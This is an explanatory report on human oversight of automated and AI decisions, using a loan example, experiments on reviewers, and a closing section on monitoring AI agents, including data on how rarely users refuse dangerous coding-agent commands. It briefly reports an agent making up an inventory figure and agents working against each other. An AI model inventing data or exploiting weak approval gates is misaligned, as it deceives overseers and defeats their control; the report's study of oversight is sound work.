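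Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, also use a route planner, but sort the possibilities by how much the driver's answers can change the result. They call it trivial monitoring if the driver accepts or rejects a single route, an endpoint action if the driver picks one of several finished routes, and an involved interaction if driver and planner go back and forth. They count a question to a person as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and they don't count stopping the process as a result.

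That is a useful test for the lender's employee in step 4. If the screen offers only "sign" and "stop", the employee can stop an unjustified rejection but can't approve the loan.

Others use the terms so broadly that the terms lose most of their meaning. Xu applies "in/on the loop" to a system's whole life, with roles for the people who define its requirements, train it, use it and hold ultimate authority over it.

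### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux propose dropping the spatial metaphor and asking what causes the result. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a result without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces results by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override a result, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

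Baum and Laux's best illustration comes from an older scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. This is a small increase in automation on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind because they classify the approval as a gate and the veto as a switch.

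Requiring approval and allowing a veto window lead to different outcomes when reviewers run out of time. Suppose the employee can read only 5,000 of this month's 7,000 files under either system. If the lender requires approval, the other 2,000 applicants wait. If it uses a veto window, they get the model's answer even though nobody has read their files.

When a person with a veto doesn't use it, it is also hard to tell why. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches carefully and rightly does nothing is still useful, because they would have stopped a bad result. However, the lender's records would look the same if nobody had been watching.

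Whether someone is a gate or a switch depends on where the process begins and ends. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a driver is a gate for lane changes, because they have to confirm each one, and a switch for the route, which the car chooses but the driver can override. The lender's employee is likewise a gate for the signed decision, but the model produces its recommendation without them.

### During, afterwards or in advance

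Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a person on the loop can act.

- **During operation.** The person can step in before a result takes effect. The delay can be long. If the lender holds all its letters until Friday and a manager checks the batch on Thursday, this still counts.
- **Afterwards.** The person reviews logs or samples every so often and changes how the system will behave in future.
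- **In advance.** The person sets limits, such as a rule that the software may not reject anyone who asks for more than €20,000.

Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as control only if, among other things, the person can see how the system works in operation and revise the limits. Managers who reconsider the cut-off of 550 every month in light of the results would meet this condition. If they chose it once and could never revisit it, they only designed the process.

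According to Baum and Laux, only the first kind of intervention can change an individual result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also considers it the most consequential. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls the time before an output takes effect the critical window for preventing harm.

This is a little too strict for loans. A lender that finds a mistake a week after rejecting an applicant can usually still offer the loan. Baum and Laux might call that a new decision, but the distinction would matter little to the applicant unless the flat they wanted to buy had been sold in the meantime. The value of a late review therefore depends on whether the harm can be reversed. The EDPS mentions systems that select people for arrest, where a wrongly identified suspect has already been harmed by the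 time an officer releases them.

### Is the person who clicks "approve" an overseer?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They conclude that oversight is always a form of being on the loop. Having to click "approve" on every case therefore does not by itself make someone an overseer.

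They use the taxonomy to compare two laws. They say the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person was present in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a person oversaw the system effectively. A well-prepared switch may therefore protect applicants better than a careless gate. Other researchers have begun to use the taxonomy. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classes its own periodic reviews as on the loop and after the fact.

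The claim doesn't fit the text of Article 14 perfectly. Overseers must be able to disregard an output, and the employee in step 4, who is a gate, does this whenever they grant a loan despite a recommendation to reject it. Baum and Laux could answer that the employee stands outside the *model's* process and corrects it from there. This answer works, but it makes almost every gate a switch for the software before it, so the distinction no longer determines who is an overseer.

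The two-person check on biometric matches is a harder case because it is plainly a gate, yet legislators put it in the article on human oversight. Baum and Laux say they are not explaining the AI Act's own terms, so their claim is best read as a proposal for how to use the word "oversight". The contrast with Article 22 is also weaker in practice, because a token signature already doesn't count as human involvement under EU guidelines.

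Often the same person has to be both gate and switch. The lender expects the employee to get through the files and also to notice when the model goes wrong, but each file they stop to question puts them further behind. Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest here. They also warn that someone who works with a system for long enough may start to think in its terms. They describe an intensive care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped by an early-warning system, so the doctor's judgment partly reflects the system even when the doctor overrules it.

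To check for this, they would ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment independently. An employee who has learned from the model that irregular income is a bad sign may never notice that the model is too harsh on self-employed applicants.

Baum and Laux suggest two remedies, and admit that neither removes the tension. The organisation can add someone at another level who doesn't process cases, or it can design the software to show where the employee's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes an easy way to get part of such a benchmark, by occasionally testing staff on cases without the system's help.

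### Oversight at several levels

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of adding people at other levels. It separates the task from the oversight of the task. Each has its own people, technology and organisation, though one person may have a role in both.

Overseers then monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, and the cycle repeats as they monitor the effects of the intervention. In step 4, the employee might notice that the model has recorded no income for an applicant who is paid by the day. They judge that this could lead the lender to reject a good borrower, decide that the lender's rules let them correct it, and enter the right figure.

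The cycle can fail at any point, and Gaube and colleagues list the conditions for it to work. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that an available action addresses the risk without unacceptable downsides.

People may have formal authority to change an outcome without being free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had the power to change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that in some places local managers, fearing scrutiny from their superiors, discouraged or forbade its use.

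Gaube and colleagues call for at least three levels of oversight:

1. At the real-time level, someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm.
2. At the systemic level, someone looks at many outputs together and changes the system, the task or the organisation.
3. At the compliance level, someone checks whether the results break the law or a contract, and can insist on changes.

In an example from hiring that transfers easily to loans, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager sees a warning about one applicant's recording, ignores the score and assesses the person independently. A technician, who sees the average scores of whole groups, can notice that non-native speakers are scoring lower and switch the scoring off. A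 compliance officer judges whether this amounts to unfair treatment and suggests a remedy.

None of the three could do the whole job alone. The hiring manager sees too few applicants to recognise a trend, and the technician doesn't know whether a particular candidate gave a good answer. The levels depend on people reporting to each other, which risks making responsibility diffuse. When the researchers filled in their template for the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

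The evidence for the framework is still thin. Teams drawn from its own authors tried it on four cases (the other three were air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis). They tested whether people could fill in the template usefully, but not whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

### Matching the person to the risk

Several proposals base the kind of human involvement on the risk. The PDPC uses a grid of the probability and severity of harm. It also considers factors such as whether the harm is reversible, whether people can get redress, and whether involving a person is feasible.

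The PDPC considers that an online shop that recommends food needs nobody in the loop, because a bad recommendation does little harm. The ride-hailing company Grab reached the same conclusion about matching drivers with passengers. It makes over 5,000 matches a minute, so if a person took four minutes to check each one, Grab would need 20,000 people checking at all times. Grab calls its approach "human-out-of-the-loop", but it keeps reviewing the model's performance, which Baum and Laux would call being on the loop afterwards.

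Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use a different grid, with the model's influence on the decision on one axis and how serious a wrong decision would be on the other. They recommend a human in command for high risk, a human in the loop for medium to medium-high risk, and a human on the loop for anything lower.

The paper rates bank loans as high on both sides, so a human should be in command, but elsewhere it describes credit approval as typically needing a human in the loop. The two may amount to much the same thing, because the officer "in command" reviews the model's recommendations and approves or overrides them, although this officer can also pause the system if it proves to be biased. The paper lists the harms of a wrong loan decision as financial losses, penalties, damage to reputation and breaches of fair-lending rules. Most of these fall on the bank. A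 grid that measured only the bank's losses could give very little weight to a wrongly rejected applicant.

Proportional oversight is sensible, since no one can check everything. But these grids treat "in the loop" as simply more oversight than "on the loop", and a rushed person approving each decision can easily be a worse safeguard than a prepared person who can stop the system. The grids also rate the use as a whole rather than each step. A lender told to put a human in command of its loans could comply by having a diligent officer at step 4, which wouldn't help the 3,000 people the software rejected at step 2.

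For all such schemes, the EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation should fix it before using it.

### Who could correct what in the loan application

| Step | Who could step in? | What could they correct? | What could they not correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoring | Staff at the credit agency | Wrong records, for every lender that buys the score | The lender's cut-off, or its decision |
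| 2. Cut-off | Managers who set it | The treatment of everyone near the line, from the next batch on | An individual case, unless someone holds the letter back |
| 3. Recommendation | The model's technicians | A pattern, such as too many rejections of self-employed people | One applicant's unusual circumstances |
| 4. Signature | The employee | Any of the 7,000 recommendations, before it takes effect | Any of the 3,000 earlier rejections |
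| 5. Appeal | The appeals officer | Any rejection that the applicant challenges | Rejections that nobody challenges, and loans that the lender should have refused |

The first of three hypothetical applicants has a score of 540 because the agency still lists a debt they repaid years ago. The software rejects them in step 2, and the employee never sees the file. The agency can correct the record, but that helps this application only if it happens before the lender fetches the score. After that, the applicant depends on the appeals officer, who must have the power to check the data behind the score. An officer who may only confirm that 540 is less than 550 will reach the same result whatever the applicant says, so by Chiodo and colleagues' test the officer isn't being asked a real question.

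The second applicant is self-employed, and the model recommends rejection. The employee or the appeals officer can still grant this loan, but neither is likely to discover that the model also recommended rejecting 200 other self-employed applicants, because colleagues handled most of those files. A technician could find this pattern by comparing the model's recommendations for self-employed applicants with those for other groups.

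The third applicant gets a loan they can't afford. People seldom appeal an approval, so step 4 is the last chance to stop the loan. The EDPS checklist recommends that audits sample both positive and negative outcomes. A lender that audits only complaints would miss this applicant.

The biggest gap is in step 2, and the lender could narrow it with little work. Suppose 400 of the 3,000 have scores between 530 and 549. The lender could hold their letters for two days while someone with authority reviewed their cases. At four minutes each, this would take about 27 hours. The software would still reject by default, but a person could change the answer before the letters went out. The other 2,600 would still depend on the agency and the appeals officer.

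### Reading everything or reading the doubtful cases

Deciding how much to review is partly arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, a lender's system produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong. Reviewers take four minutes per output and catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they review. The lender can have them review everything, or only the 1,500 outputs with the lowest model confidence, which are assumed here to contain 300 of the 500 errors.

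| What reviewers read | Errors in those cases | Errors caught | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases | 500 | 300 | 667 |
| The 1,500 least certain | 300 | 180 | 100 |
| A random 1,500 | 75 | 45 | 100 |

Reading only the doubtful cases catches 1.8 errors an hour, four times the rate of reading everything. Reading the remaining 8,500 cases would catch 120 more errors but take nearly five hours per error. A lender might well decide that this is too expensive, but the 120 applicants affected would probably want those errors caught.

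The first assumption, that there are 500 errors, is hard to check. The lender can find out that a borrower didn't repay, but it seldom learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid, because it never lent them the money. The number of wrongful rejections is therefore an estimate. Adding wrongful rejections to wrongful approvals also treats the two as equally bad.

Selecting doubtful cases for review works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. The EDPS warns that automated systems are often poor at detecting their own limits, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not hand the case to a person. An outdated debt on the agency's record, for example, would make the model confidently wrong. If the 1,500 doubtful cases contained only 20% of the errors, reviewers would catch 60, only 15 more than the 45 they would catch in a random sample.

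The 60% detection rate is invented and applied to every case, but doubtful files may be harder to judge. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors in those files, they would catch 120. Reviewers may also become less alert when they read every file, because only one in 20 contains an error, compared with one in five of the doubtful files.

The four minutes per case is also an average. If the doubtful cases took ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 250 hours. The table counts the errors that reviewers catch, but catching an error helps an applicant only if the reviewer can still change the result.

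The most important omission may be reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reverse 2% of the correct outputs they read. Reading all 10,000 cases then fixes 300 errors and creates 190, a net gain of 110. Reading only the 1,500 doubtful cases fixes 180 and creates 24, a net gain of 156. With the other figures unchanged, reading only the doubtful cases leaves fewer errors than reading everything whenever reviewers wrongly reverse more than about 1.45% of the correct outputs they read.

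If a person reads only the doubtful cases, the decisions on the other 8,500 applicants may be solely automated, and the lender would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The lender can also combine the two methods. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for audits. If reviewers read a random 850 of the 8,500 confident cases, they would spend another 57 hours and catch about 12 of the 20 errors in that sample. This is an inefficient way to correct individual results. But if most of the 12 errors involved self-employed applicants, the technicians could look for a related fault in the model, and fixing it could prevent errors in files that no reviewer would have opened.

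## Do human overseers catch errors in practice?

Detection rates in experiments vary widely around the 60% assumed for the lender. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists got the right answer one time in five when the machine's suggestion was wrong. In another, law students found 17 of 18 mistakes of one kind in court files. Much of this difference seems to depend on whether people have anything to check the machine's answer against.

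### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory adviser

The experiment closest to the loan application comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy to choose whom to lend to or hire.

The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they recruited 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of play money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and could return as much as they liked. On average, they did 61 sums and returned 108 units.

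The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they picked had done. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

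Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory models as often as the fair ones, and afterwards they rated the two as equally fair. They didn't follow either very much. Even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by the borrowers whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
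| Units repaid if bankers had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done by the people whom HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done if HR staff had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and the AI's advice didn't improve their choices. They would have earned more by always following the advice, but the table may overstate the models' lead because the researchers had no separate group of applicants for testing.

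In the conference version of *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice), not automation bias.

Even so, the models changed who got the jobs and loans. The discriminatory models made the professionals less likely to choose Italians and shifted their choices towards men. Professionals without AI had favoured women, and according to the conference paper, the discriminatory models turned this preference into a bias against women. The longer report describes the preference for women as reversed in its summary but only as reduced in its detailed results. The fair models removed the gender gap, but German professionals with a fair model still preferred Germans.

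A person making 12 choices would not notice a push of five percentage points towards one group, but over 1,000 choices it would shift 50 jobs or loans to that group.

The experiment is a good test of whether people discount advice they know to be discriminatory. It is a weaker test of whether a loan officer would spot a mistake, because the professionals saw only the same few characteristics as the model, could not check bank statements or phone anyone, and had only a few euros at stake.

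The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. The interviewees mostly saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody had told them whether their choices, or the AI's, had turned out well.

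### When experts trust the machine too much

Doctors in experiments have often made the opposite mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

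All groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%. The AI was fake, though, and few hospitals would keep a tool that made so many mistakes.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also says that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias.

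Part of the reason the radiologists trusted the AI too much and the bankers too little may be that the radiologists had just watched it get ten cases right, while the bankers never found out whether it was any good. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Clinicians do much better at correcting notes. Some clinics use speech recognition to draft appointment notes, which a clinician then edits. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, whereas a radiologist has only the image that the AI has already rated. Even then, omissions are hard to catch, because the clinician has to notice what is missing.

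### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Courts in the United States review millions of default judgments a year. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other never responded. In debt cases, the side that didn't respond is usually an individual. Court lawyers in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case, and in that time they must check more than a dozen legal requirements.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments. They found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%, and that another 32% contained errors the creditor should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had granted all six. Trained people had reviewed every case without AI, so misleading AI output cannot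 explain the errors they missed.

The researchers then built an AI assistant with the court's help. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer, so the reviewer can look them up.

In a test of the assistant, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, had the assistant. They were about 5 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements, and took 26% less time. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked for more than it was entitled to. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, and students without it 11. For defects that should have ended the case, the figures were nine and eight out of 11, which is too small a difference to mean much.

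The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they sometimes accepted a wrong answer on a point that unaided students got right. Worledge and colleagues designed the quotations to prevent this over-reliance, because earlier research had found that explanations reduce it when people can use them to check the answer, but can increase it when the explanations only describe the AI's reasoning.

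The result is encouraging, but the students had more time than court staff get. They were also only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides clearer evidence that the assistant helped the students than that the students improved on the assistant.

### A field trial in child protection

The best evidence from real decisions comes from an American child protection agency. Its social workers meet every weekday morning in teams of about five to decide which reported families to investigate, and they can investigate only about 30%.

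*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children. For some families, the child protection team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted, from past records, how likely the child was to end up in foster care within two years. The team did not have to consult the score or follow it.

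Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams became better at telling which families were safe to leave alone, since the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than similar children in the control group. The reduction did not come from investigating more families or more of the children with high scores.

Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left teams more time for the new report, which the algorithm did not use. Teams with the score talked more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained words like "unclear".

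Like the law students' results, this is mainly evidence that a tool can help people. The researchers couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone, but again not by a statistically significant margin. The estimates also suggest that using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of considerably more Hispanic and low-income families than the social workers investigated, without protecting their children any better than the teams with the score did.

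### What changed after the 2019 experiments

Much of the scepticism about human oversight goes back to online experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, in which people made predictions using algorithmic risk scores. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, people who saw the algorithm's recommendation predicted better than people who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. On average, their changes to its advice made the results worse. Gaube and colleagues cite the work as evidence that human oversight can introduce errors and biases.

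Later research on real judges only partly supports the hope that professionals would do better than online participants, whose decisions have no real consequences. *Man and machine* describes a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that age, employment, marital status and race all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's sentencing advice. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. But the review also reports a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, so an average can hide a few people whose overrides are useful.

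The evidence on lenders is less encouraging. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A loan officer who approves an application the model rejected may be correcting a mistake or acting on a personal liking for the applicant.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

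Green (2022) concluded that if people can't oversee algorithms well, a law requiring them to do so may be worse than no law, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's warning that such policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

Suppose the model in the loan example has been rejecting reliable self-employed people for a year. The lender can point out that an employee signed every rejection. The employee, who had 20 seconds per file, then gets the blame for a fault in software that somebody else chose. Green would instead require public agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

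Wilson and colleagues call the problem "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". A person controlling a robot receives information from its sensors and sends instructions to its motors, which forms a loop. Loan decisions usually lack this loop because nothing comes back after the decision goes to the applicant. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who reads that a decision system has a human in the loop to ask what effect that person has and whether there is any evidence of it.

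Wilson and colleagues give good advice, but they go too far when they infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. They cite a review of over 100 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two where the AI outperformed the people, and better where it didn't.

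That doesn't follow, because the review compares the team with its best member. Suppose people alone get 70% of cases right. With an AI that gets 65%, the team might reach 75%, five points better than the people alone. With an AI that gets 90%, the team might reach 85%, five points worse than the AI alone. Applicants are still better off with the second team, because it gets more cases right. The review gives a lender with a very accurate model a reason to doubt whether its staff should change individual results, but not a reason to prefer a worse model.

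The usual reply to Green is that oversight fails under bad conditions, and that organisations can change those conditions. Sterz and colleagues list four, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise. An overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- **causal power**, the means to intervene;
- **epistemic access**, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it;
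- **self-control**, which they may lose if they are exhausted or drunk; and
- **fitting intentions**, the motivation to do the job properly.

The list helps explain some of the results above. The Los Angeles court lawyers could refuse a judgment but had too little time to find out when they should. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could choose freely but had no information that the model lacked, and in interviews some put their employer's interests before fairness.

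The list is harder to use for predicting who will succeed. The experienced radiologists had the power to disagree, long training and presumably good intentions, and they still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong. If failing to recognise the mistakes means they lacked epistemic access, then nobody can tell whether an overseer meets the conditions without first testing whether they catch errors.

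Faas and colleagues studied how overseers experience the work. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make or concentrated on borderline marks. Some preferred to check tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which did little to help the other students.

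The participants wanted a clear idea of their responsibilities, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job design to produce twelve considerations for designers of oversight software. The considerations are plausible, but they are based on what people said they needed rather than on how many errors people caught with the new designs.

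The child protection trial shows that Green's pessimism about human oversight isn't always justified. Still, Green is right that those who rely on oversight should have to show that it works. For example, a lender that relies on its employees to catch errors should be able to say how many they catch.

### Why compliance is hard to test

Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier ask what it means legally for overseers to be "aware" of automation bias under Article 14 of the AI Act. A provider could show that it put a warning in the manual or that employees can define the term in a quiz, but neither is evidence that anyone behaves differently. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were explicitly warned that their AI might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed that AI as much as others followed the fair one.

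Employees' own accounts of how much they rely on the AI may be a poor guide for inspectors, since Gaudeul and colleagues found no relationship between reported and actual reliance. Measuring oversight activity is not much better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that write software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The study therefore distinguishes between how well people think they are overseeing, what they do, and whether their oversight works.

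Better software can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A lender that tested such a display only by measuring its staff's speed and confidence would conclude that oversight had improved, even if their decisions were no more accurate.

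The most direct test, which the draft European standard may require of providers, is to plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. The psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues have discussed how to test overseers' effectiveness at catching errors. Such testing is difficult because a precise estimate requires many errors. If the lender hides 20 wrong recommendations among real files and its employees catch 12, they have caught 60%, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. But if one file in 20 contains an error, as in the lender's example, the employees must read 4,000 files to encounter 200 errors, which takes 267 hours at four minutes each. The lender could save time by making errors more frequent, but that would probably make employees more alert than usual.

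The lender also has to count correct recommendations that employees wrongly overturn, since an employee who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error. The lender should repeat the test whenever the model or the workload changes significantly.

Whether human oversight succeeds depends on the goal it is judged against. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. The second is detecting errors and deciding whether to override them. The third is synergy, in which the person and AI together do better than either alone. The law students met the second goal fairly well, but there is no firm evidence that they met the third. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not specify which goal that means.

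Companies are not well prepared for this sort of testing. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work with AI in companies in Ireland and the UK. Eight mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI, 11 mentioned a lack of AI-specific standards, and two said that auditors face financial pressure to sign off. The sample is small and comes from the researchers' own contacts, but an auditor under such pressure will be tempted to check only that the training certificates exist.

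### What this means for where to put people

Most of these experiments involve people who review every case, like the employee in step 4 of the loan application. They suggest that such reviewers help mainly when they can check the recommendation against information the model didn't use, or can verify it quickly from the file. The lender should therefore give the employee the bank statements, with the relevant lines marked, and let them phone the applicant. If the employee sees only a score and the figures behind it, the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that the review will add little except the employee's own preferences.

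Some evidence supports sending people only the difficult cases. The social workers' gains came almost entirely from complicated cases, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous ones. *Unequal Uncertainty*, however, warns that if a lender asks staff to reconsider whenever the model is uncertain, they may reject people the model would have accepted, and applicants from disadvantaged groups could end up worse off than with the model alone. A lender that sends uncertain cases to staff should compare the overrides for different groups.

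None of these experiments tests sampling directly. But Gaudeul and colleagues could detect the discrimination only because they had nearly 17,000 choices to compare. This supports having a technician compare results across groups, in addition to having an employee at step 4.

The experiments don't test appeals either, but the Los Angeles cases are a reason not to rely too heavily on appeals. Only 6% of people sued for debt there respond. Rejected loan applicants might be more willing to complain, but if they responded at the same rate, an appeals officer who corrected every mistake they raised would still miss most mistakes.

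Little of this evidence comes from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and says that studies of how people oversee AI in real settings are only beginning. A short experiment can't show what happens to an employee's attention after months of reading files that are nearly always right.

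## Where do people belong when AI agents act in many steps?

The lender in the loan example knows its five steps in advance, so it can put an employee at step 4. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. It works out the steps as it goes, and may take eight actions for one customer and eighty for the next, so nobody can decide in advance which step to put an employee at.

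Guidance on agents therefore mostly ties oversight to kinds of action, such as making payments, wherever they occur in a task. The most detailed official example is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which launched it in January and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

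### A refund from message to payment

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a €60 kettle arrived broken, attaches a photo, and asks for the money to go to a new bank account. The agent might do the following:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the message and look at the photo | There is nothing to undo |
| 2. Look up the order and the refund policy | There is nothing to undo |
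| 3. Record the kettle as damaged in delivery | Yes, by correcting the record |
| 4. Replace the customer's bank details | Yes, until a payment goes out |
| 5. Tell the warehouse not to expect a return | Yes, until the customer throws the kettle away |
| 6. Pay €60 | Not reliably, though the shop can ask for the money back |
| 7. Email the customer to confirm | No |
| 8. Delete the photo and close the case | It can reopen the case but can't recover the photo |

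Payments, messages and permanent deletions are also IMDA's examples of irreversible actions.

It isn't obvious which of the eight actions is the decision. The agent had in effect decided by action 3, because the shop's policy grants a refund for anything damaged in delivery, even though the payment looks like the decision. There is also no natural last step, since the agent starts again if the customer answers the email.

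Each action also looks harmless on its own, because shops routinely change customers' bank details and refund broken kettles. But if the message came from someone who had broken into the customer's account, actions 4 and 6 together send the shop's money to a thief. An employee who sees only "Pay €60 for damaged goods?" will say yes, because they can't see that the bank details changed a minute earlier.

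Accidental errors can build up in the same way. In IMDA's example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, and later steps then order far too much or too little stock. Two agents can also work against each other. One might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks refunds above a certain amount, so a customer could be promised a refund in writing but not receive it.

### Approving every action

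The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve everything. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and each refund needs eight approvals of 15 seconds, that is about 33 hours of work a day, and people would probably review the requests poorly.

The best figures on this come from software development, where agents are most common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

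In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

An automated check that evaluates each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check would have let through, so adding a person to the check would have raised the total to 943.

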